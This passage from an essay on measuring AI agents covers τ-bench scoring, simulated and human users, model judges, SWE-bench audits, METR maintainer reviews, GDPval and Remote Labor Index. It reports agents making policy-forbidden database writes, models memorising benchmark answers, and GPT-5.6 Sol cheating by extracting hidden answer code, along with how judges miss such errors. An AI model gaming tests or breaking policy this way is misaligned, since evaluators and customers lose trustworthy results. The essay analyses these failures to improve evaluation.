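where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. Simply raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, and this shortcut is too high on average.

In the 2024 experiments, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. A 61% chance of success on every task would have given a pass^8 of only 2%, so the agent must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and much less often on others.

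The simulated user also affects pass^k. It words its requests differently in each run and sometimes makes mistakes, so a low pass^k could come from erratic behavior by the agent, the simulated user or both.

### Giving the customer tools

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the shop and the airline and added a telecom helpdesk where the customer has tools too. The agent can enable roaming in the company's system, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent has to give instructions that the customer can follow. Agents succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled all the tools.

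The telecom tasks also reduce the risk of wrong stored answers. Barres and colleagues wrote a set of small faults, each with a function that creates it, a function that fixes it, and an assertion about the final state, such as that the phone has service. They combined the faults into 2,285 tasks and selected 114. For each task, a program confirmed that the full set of fixes satisfied the assertions and that an incomplete set did not. The score depends only on these assertions, so an agent gets credit for any sequence of actions that satisfies them. An unwanted change elsewhere in the customer's account doesn't affect the score unless an assertion covers it.

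The tools also reduced the simulated user's errors, because the mock phone determines what the user can observe and do. The error rate was 16% in telecom, including 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% in τ-bench's retail tasks.

### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and used it to audit ten popular benchmarks for two kinds of validity. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Outcome validity means the scorer reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Both are narrower than validity in general, since a benchmark could have both and still predict little about an agent's performance at work.

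Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

The flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks comes from requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so does an agent that returns only empty responses. Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The gap of one or two tasks is too small to show that the do-nothing agent is better, but the GPT-4o agent's overall score gave no evidence that it was more useful than an agent that does nothing.

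The do-nothing agent is also perfectly consistent. Its pass^8 is 38%, the same as its success rate on a single attempt, while an erratic agent's pass^k falls as *k* rises. Repeating the runs would therefore make the do-nothing agent look better by comparison. The program correctly reports that the two databases match, but an unchanged database does not prove that the agent understood the policy and refused the request.

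Separate scores for requests that need a database change and requests that need a refusal would expose the problem, because the silent agent would fail every request in the first group. An evaluator could also check that the agent told the customer why it was refusing. τ²-bench supports checks on the conversation, including conditions written in plain language, but a person or a model then has to judge whether the agent met them.

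*MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on model training, reports that the latest τ²-bench release includes more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks. There are 165 of these tasks in total, so mistakes must have been common even if some tasks needed several fixes. Scores from the original and repaired versions are not comparable.

Using the same release doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user, whereas τ-bench originally used GPT-4. It also excluded crashed runs from the score, even when the agent had caused the crash with a malformed tool call. Up to 10% of runs could be excluded this way, which inflates the scores of agents that make such calls.

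### Simulated customers and people

Real customers are slow and expensive to recruit, so most evaluators use simulated ones. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's score. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader who saw these two rates in separate papers could easily think they came from two agents, one better than the other.

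Seshadri and colleagues then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had sorted these tasks into six levels of difficulty by running each one five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. At each level they took the absolute difference between the agent's success with people and its success with the simulated user. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of human conversations.

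With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, fairly close to the 50% it achieved with the simulated user. But the calibration error was 15.1 points, because success rates with the simulated user were too low on some tasks and too high on others. On tasks the agent had never solved with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks it had solved 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

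Some of this pattern is probably regression to the mean, because five runs measure a task's difficulty poorly. A task with a true success rate of 25% will fail all five runs about 24% of the time and end up in the hardest group, but it would probably look easier in a second test, even with the same simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the simulation with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, which could reflect the new prompt, chance or both. Comparing the human results with new runs under the original prompt would help separate the two.

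Regression to the mean is a much weaker explanation for the differences between groups, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people over 55, the gap in success was wider, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although there were only 22 Black Americans in that comparison. For participants aged 18 to 34 in the other countries, the calibration error was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

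A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found that simulated users tend to make the agent's job easier. It had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. When GPT-4o played the customer, it used polite language in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and wrote short messages in 1%, compared with 29% for people.

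Prompting has not solved this so far. The less polite customer in Seshadri and colleagues' study was a better match for speakers of African American Vernacular English, Indians and Kenyans, but a worse one for speakers of Standard American English and Nigerians. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. The simulated user became more humanlike in some respects, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

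The human participants followed a script rather than acting as real customers, and the stored database is correct only if they followed it properly. If a participant forgets to mention the second item on the list, the agent scores 0 even though it did everything the participant asked. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. Some of the drop in success with people may therefore come from scoring the agent against a script, which real customers don't have.

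It is also unclear how much simulated users distort comparisons between agents, because both studies measured the gap mainly with a single agent. A simulator that raises every agent's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. But a company that wants to know how often an agent will satisfy its own customers needs accurate scores as well as a correct ranking.

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the end-state check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their answers can't replace the check, because a customer can be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids or disappointed by a correct refusal. The study also used the original tasks, some of which had wrong stored answers. Even so, the scores differ from customers' judgments so often that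 they are weak evidence of customer satisfaction.

### Four scores for the same conversation

A live service has no stored database showing how each conversation should have ended. Its operators often ask a model judge to read the transcript instead. Sungbin Im tested whether the two methods are interchangeable in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using 90 airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench. Two agent models attempted every task three times under each of four safeguard settings, which gave 2,160 episodes. Im scored each episode in four ways:

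- the benchmark's own end-state check
- a model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which read the transcript and the tool calls
- the same judge with the policy document added
- a simple rule that compared whether the task called for a write, meaning a change to the database, with whether the agent made one

The judge assessed every episode twice and gave the same verdict in 98.2% of cases, but it agreed with the end-state check in only 56.2%. Based on Im's counts, the judge passed about 96% of all episodes, including 929 of the 1,007 that failed the check. Two scorers with these pass rates would agree 53% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.07. Kappa between the judge's own two verdicts is roughly 0.8, which is still good.

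To find out which scorer was right, Im and a colleague at the same company labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic scores or the stored answers. They judged whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for the request, 0.48 for the database decision and 0.32 for policy compliance. They clarified the policy criterion and labelled compliance again, but kappa was still only 0.31. They then settled their remaining disagreements by discussing the evidence, much as Moss had proposed for portfolios, and kept a record of their separate labels.

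In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent made a forbidden write. In a typical case, the agent cancels a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel it, and the conversation ends politely. All the judges in the table, including the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, read complete transcripts. An episode counts as fully correct if the people approved of it on all three axes.

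| Scorer | Agreement with people on the request | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | 82% | 0 | 9 |
| Write rule | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |

In the main experiment, where the judge read shortened transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11 forbidden writes with or without the policy document. The policy made the stronger judge stricter but no better at distinguishing correct episodes from incorrect ones. That judge passed 6 of the forbidden writes without the policy. With it, the judge caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes, so an operator would have to recheck most of the correct episodes.

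Eleven cases are too few for precise error rates. Even if the cases were independent, 6 passes out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%, and episodes from the same task are not independent. All the judges also came from one company. The evidence that the weaker judges miss most forbidden writes is fairly strong, but the size of the improvement from a stronger judge is uncertain.

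The write rule's perfect record on forbidden writes follows from how Im defined them. An episode counted as a forbidden write if the people thought the database decision was wrong and the task called for no write, and the rule flags every write on such a task. A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which the people judged the database decision wrong for any reason. The rule caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the end-state check caught 40. In most of the episodes the rule missed, a change was needed but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

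The rule also relies on the answer key to establish whether a task calls for a write. Im suggests that a live service could specify this in advance for each type of request. That would be difficult for airline cancellations, because the policy permits some and forbids others. Somebody would have to apply the policy to each reservation, which is what the model judges got wrong. The comparison therefore supports recording every database change and checking it against explicit rules where they exist, but it doesn't show that a simple rule can replace a judge in a live service.

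None of the four scoring methods measured policy compliance well. The end-state check matched the human labels 65% of the time, while labelling every episode compliant would have matched them 69% of the time. The human labels for compliance were unreliable, so the ranking of the scorers means little. But a check of the final database can't establish compliance, because an agent can break a rule and still reach the right result, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start. If it processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm, the database will look the same as if it had asked. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), who found such hidden violations in 8% to 17% of the calls that changed τ²-bench's airline database. To catch them, an evaluator has to examine the conversation and the order of the tool calls as well as the final state.

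## Code changes judged by tests and by project maintainers

A customer-service task can have a single correct final database, but programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. Comparing an agent's code with a stored solution would reject many correct fixes, so coding benchmarks run the changed software and test how it behaves. Project maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later, and tests measure little of this.

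### How a repository issue becomes a scored task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that somebody has already resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change.

A program then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes if the agent has fixed the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, which checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

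One task concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs but ignores the type hints in them. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the project's tests import it by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails, because the tests crash before they check anything.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that 5–10% of those 500 problems had errors.

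### OpenAI's two audits

That estimate now looks too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of 138 problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one implementation, like the function name above. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description left out. For example, one original pull request had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

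The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. Overly strict tests are one reason a model fails, so problems with such tests were more likely to be chosen. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the flawed share of the whole benchmark would be about 16%. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, because problems with such tests are easier to pass and would rarely have entered the sample.

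OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the release in which the project had introduced it.

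Scores have risen much further since. On September 1, 2026, the best result on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* was 97.0%, or 485 of the 500 problems, by Claude Opus 5. Unless somebody had repaired the tests, the model solved at least 67 of the 82 flawed problems. It may have inferred some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but it may also have memorized them in training.

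OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its tasks were longer and more realistic. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of this benchmark, which this time screened every task. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for further review. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

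These percentages refer to all 731 tasks, so they are comparable with the 16% for SWE-bench Verified, not the 59.4%. Neither benchmark's figure includes flaws in tasks that the auditors never reviewed. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro covered the same 286 tasks but differed by 49 tasks. Whether a test is fair is a matter of judgement, and people and agents judged it differently. VentureBeat reported a similar figure from Datacurve, which found that about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro verdicts it reviewed were wrong. Datacurve has a rival benchmark and therefore an interest in the result.

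OpenAI blames the source of the tasks. People wrote the issues and pull requests to work with each other, often over long discussions, so the description, code and tests don't always match. Using real issues made the tasks realistic but the automatic scoring less valid. Scoring stayed fairly repeatable, though only under fixed conditions. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its systems. Models also scored significantly higher after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

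### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

Tests can also be too lenient. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this in its August 2025 *Research Update*. Its staff took 18 issues in two large open-source projects from METR's trial of developer productivity and gave them to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. The staff then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four that had passed. The study was small, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects.

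In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 issues. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, which are all projects in SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and included GPT-5. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave a main reason when they didn't accept it.

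The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them whether a human or an AI had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

The main analysis used the 265 AI-written changes that passed the tests and assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed. On average, the models' success rate was 34.9 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests. After METR adjusted for the human baseline, the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). Together, the two gaps imply average success rates of about 58% with tests and 23% with maintainers (33% after adjustment).

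The maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written ones. Some of their objections concerned style, but they also found changes that broke other code or didn't fix the issue, which are errors the tests were meant to catch.

METR's reviewers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable. When METR counted changes more than 80% of the way there as successes, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Disagreement over finishing touches therefore explains part of the gap but probably not most of it.

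### Dividing by the human baseline

The adjusted score is the share of a model's changes that maintainers accept, divided by the share they accept of human changes that were good enough to merge. If those shares are 34% and 68%, the adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. The reasoning is that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good work, so the changes they accept are only 68% of the good ones.

METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes and has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. The table shows how a raw score of 34% and the average gap would change across that range, with everything else held fixed.

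| Acceptance of good human changes | A raw 34% becomes | Average gap between tests and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 63% | about 15 points |
| 68% | 50% | 24 points |
| 80% | 43% | about 29 points |
| 100% (no adjustment) | 34% | 35 points |

A single model's adjusted score is therefore quite uncertain, but there is little doubt that the gap exists. It would disappear only if the true baseline were about 40%, which is well below the interval.

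The table leaves out uncertainty from the choice of reviewers. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect either higher project standards or an unusually strict reviewer. METR calculated its intervals by resampling code changes, so they don't account for how much the result might shift with four different maintainers.

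The study also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, which OpenAI's audit gives some reason to doubt. METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. But with so few issues, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 19%, and METR didn't pick the changes at random. If maintainers would accept 19% of all failed changes, the adjusted gap would shrink by about half.

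### Do reviewers treat AI and human work alike?

Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones. They might reject the AI-written ones more often if they dislike AI-written code and can recognise it. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have guessed the source of a change from typical mistakes or style.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. To isolate the effect of disclosing AI use, they randomly varied whether the code's author was described as having used AI, and also whether the author was described as junior or senior. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.13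 to a rise of 0.06. A senior title raised the ratings by 0.18.

But nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a Chinese technology company, where Gai and colleagues found a clear penalty for AI use that came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. The label's effect therefore seems to depend on the reviewer, and four maintainers are too few to assume they resemble Microsoft's engineers. In addition, the Microsoft study measured ratings rather than decisions to merge, and some participants may not have noticed the label.

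Even without prejudice, reviewers could wrongly reject AI-written changes more often than human ones. The human changes had already been through a real review, so many were probably well above the standard for merging, and a change that barely meets that standard is easier to reject by mistake. If maintainers accepted only half of the AI-written changes that deserved merging, a raw 34% would mean a true share of 68%, and the adjustment would be too small. Reviewers might also have accepted some human changes because they recognised them as already in the project. That would make the baseline too high, which would also make the AI scores too low.

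Maintainers can also err in the other direction by accepting bad changes, but the division assumes they never do. If they accepted one in ten bad changes, a raw 34% would correspond to a true share of about 41% instead of 50%.

### Noise or changed standards

The correction also assumes that the maintainers' standards haven't changed since the projects merged the human changes. If a project has become stricter, some of the rejections of human changes were right by today's standards. Whether to correct for those rejections depends on the claim. An estimate of how often maintainers would merge the AI-written changes today should not correct for higher standards, because the changes would have to meet them. If changed standards explained every rejected human change, the right estimate would be the raw 34%.

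The maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so most of the faults they found must have been small. Slightly higher standards and differences in taste would explain this equally well. A second review by another current maintainer would help to separate the two, because standards had probably risen if both rejected the same human changes, whereas the decisions were noisy if they rejected different ones. METR divided the scikit-learn changes between its two reviewers, so the study has no measure of inter-rater agreement.

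Other evidence suggests that much of it is noise. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions they studied received both positive and negative scores. When the opposing scores were equally strong, the projects eventually merged the change 71% of the time. Unlike METR's reviewers, these reviewers could respond to each other, so the figures don't directly estimate how often independent reviewers would disagree.

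### A fairer test of agents

METR's review was closer to real work than a test score is, but it still differed from how maintainers normally work. The maintainers didn't have continuous integration, the automatic checks that usually run on every proposed change. METR told them that the changes had passed tests and asked them to ignore the lack of new tests, which was generous to the agents. The agents also got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the change. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write mergeable code, since better instructions or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the faults.

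The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also a year old. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The study gives strong evidence of a gap for these five models, but almost no evidence of how large the gap is for current models.

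One way to avoid a new human review for every model is to record the maintainers' requirements in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Introducing FrontierCode* at Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. They chose which requirements would block a merge and which would only lower the score. Some checks are ordinary tests, and others use a language model to judge style or to adapt a test to the names that the agent chose. Adapting the test would have kept the differently named function in the earlier example from failing.

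Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer scoring errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but Cognition made that comparison itself. Their example task also shows that a result can depend on one maintainer's taste. An agent printed the first line of a warning through a new logging function and the remaining lines directly to the same output. The program behaved identically, but the agent failed because the maintainer would only merge code that used the new function consistently. That condition is defensible, since somebody might later change where the function sends its output. Another maintainer might still have accepted the change with a comment, and the benchmark's scores can't show how often that would happen.

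### Three time horizons for one model

METR often reports results as a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to the agent's success at tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged success. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths.

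In June 2026 METR (2026) reported an even larger effect of scoring, this time on its own set of software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in more of its runs, as far as METR could detect, than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

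| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The last estimate is almost seven times the upper end of the first interval. This can happen because a confidence interval shows only how much an estimate could vary by chance under one scoring rule, not how much it would change under a different rule.

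Suppose an agent makes ten runs on a group of long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the four runs with cheating. With ten runs, the 30% has a standard error of about 14 points. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, the standard error falls below 2 points, but the success rate still ranges from 30% to 70% depending on how the evaluator treats cheating.

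A time horizon exaggerates such differences because it depends on where the curve crosses 50%. If the success rate on the longest tasks rises from 30% to 70%, the curve no longer crosses 50% within the range of the data, and the evaluator has to extrapolate to tasks longer than any tested. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so changing the scores of a few runs can move the estimate a lot.

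Which rule to use depends on the claim. An employer who wants finished work should count cheating as failure, because an extracted answer doesn't complete the job. That rule may be too harsh for a claim about what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success is rarely useful, because it measures only how often the model can obtain a passing score.

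Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as it did on the runs where it didn't cheat. If it cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it, the remaining runs overstate its ability. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but any cheating it doesn't detect counts as success, so the 11.3-hour figure depends partly on how good the detection was. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also influence how often a model cheats. It didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it based its judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

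## Professional work compared blind by experts

Programmers can test an agent's code by running it, but someone who knows the trade has to judge the quality of a legal memo or a floor plan. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built on such judgments. Experts compare two pieces of work on the same task, one by a professional and one by an AI model, without knowing which is which. They choose the better one rather than giving each a mark.

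### How GDPval got its tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues selected 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those that consist mainly of computer work. GPT-4o classified the tasks in the US government's occupational database as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance, were digital.

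Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own past work. Each task includes a request, the professional's finished work, and usually some reference files. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and used the same 220 for its main results. Half of the 220 take a professional five hours or more. In one, an audio technician draws a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor in place and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. A program could check the numbering, but it couldn't easily check whether the crew at a venue would find the plan clear.

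Experts rated the 220 tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for representativeness, which is good evidence of content validity for the individual tasks. Their coverage is more limited, since they involve 208 of the 1,470 kinds of task in the government database, and five tasks can't represent everything a lawyer or a nurse does.

For each comparison, an expert in the occupation received the request, the reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding wasn't perfect, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. In October 2025 the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as its competitor would score above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 55%.

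### Why a comparison is easier to repeat than a mark

Suppose the firm with the supplier invoices asks two accountants to mark two month-end reports out of 10:

| | Employee's report | Agent's report | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient accountant | 8 | 7 | Employee's |
| Strict accountant | 5 | 4 | Employee's |

With a pass mark of 6, the lenient accountant passes both reports and the strict one fails both, but they agree on which is better. Ranking cancels out differences in strictness but not in taste. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on layout and formatting and GPT-5 on accuracy, so experts who cared less about appearance might have ranked the two models differently.

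The comparison also doesn't show how good either report is. If the strict accountant is right, neither report is usable, but the employee's still wins. The result also depends on which human the agent is compared with. Suppose an agent writes five reports that deserve marks of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the firm can use any report that deserves at least a 6. Three of the five, or 60%, are usable. The agent wins or ties 80% of the time against an employee whose reports always deserve a 5, but only 40% of the time against one whose reports always deserve a 7.

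GDPval has only one human-made piece of work for each task, so if the professional did worse than usual, the AI is compared against a lower standard. More graders can't fix this, because they all see the same human work.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was when it lost. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, and about 26% were "bad". Nearly half described the work as acceptable but weaker than the human version. In the remaining 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5's version was better. The win rate counts each of these cases as one loss, although an employer would treat them very differently.

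### Ties, chance and 71% agreement

Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%, and agreement between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5 averaged 65.7%. Each verdict is scored 1 if the model's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's is better, and agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between two verdicts. If one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement, so a grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

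The table shows how often two graders would agree if they gave verdicts at random, in the proportions on the left:

| Model wins / ties / losses | Identical verdicts | Agreement with half credit |
|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% | 56% |
| 45% / 10% / 45% | 42% | 51% |
| 12.5% / 0% / 87.5% | 78% | 78% |

In the first two rows, the agreement expected by chance is 51% to 56%, so the experts' 70.8% corresponds to a weighted kappa of about 0.34 to 0.41. The automated grader's kappa is about 0.23 to 0.31. The five-point gap between the two agreement rates is a quarter to a third of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

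The last row is close to the win rate of GPT-4o, which won about 12.5% of the time, so chance alone produces more agreement about weak models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models. The 70.8% average includes those models, so it probably overstates how well experts agree when the work is close in quality.

The overall win rate can be reliable even though experts agree only moderately on single comparisons, because much of the noise averages out. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is between about 1 point, if all the comparisons were independent, and about 3 points, if the nine comparisons on each task always came out the same way. For a single occupation, with five tasks, the standard error could be as large as 22 points, so GDPval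 provides little evidence about how well AI does any one job.

### Would a client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI tried to measure the level of quality, which a win rate does not show. For *Remote Labor Index*, they collected freelance projects and asked whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work as the commissioned job.

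Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold samples of their past work. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that didn't suit a standard test, such as photography on location, search-engine optimisation (where results take time to appear) and back-end programming. They received 550 projects from 358 freelancers, filtered them and added some from elsewhere. The final 240 projects cover 23 of the categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. They kept 230 of the projects private so that the answers would stay out of training data.

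Three evaluators compare each piece of AI work with the professional's and judge whether it is work a client wouldn't accept, work as good as the professional's that a client would accept, or better. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards.

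Evaluators know which version is the professional's, so the test isn't blind, and this could make them harsher on the AI's work. They also have at most 20 minutes per project, much less time than GDPval's experts took. The professional's version still influences the verdict, though less than in a pure comparison, because the AI's work can't pass just by beating a poor professional version.

### Agreement when nearly everything fails

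Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts. When they judged which of two AI agents' work was closer to completing the project, they agreed only 56.9% of the time. This seems to contradict the argument that comparisons are easier to repeat.

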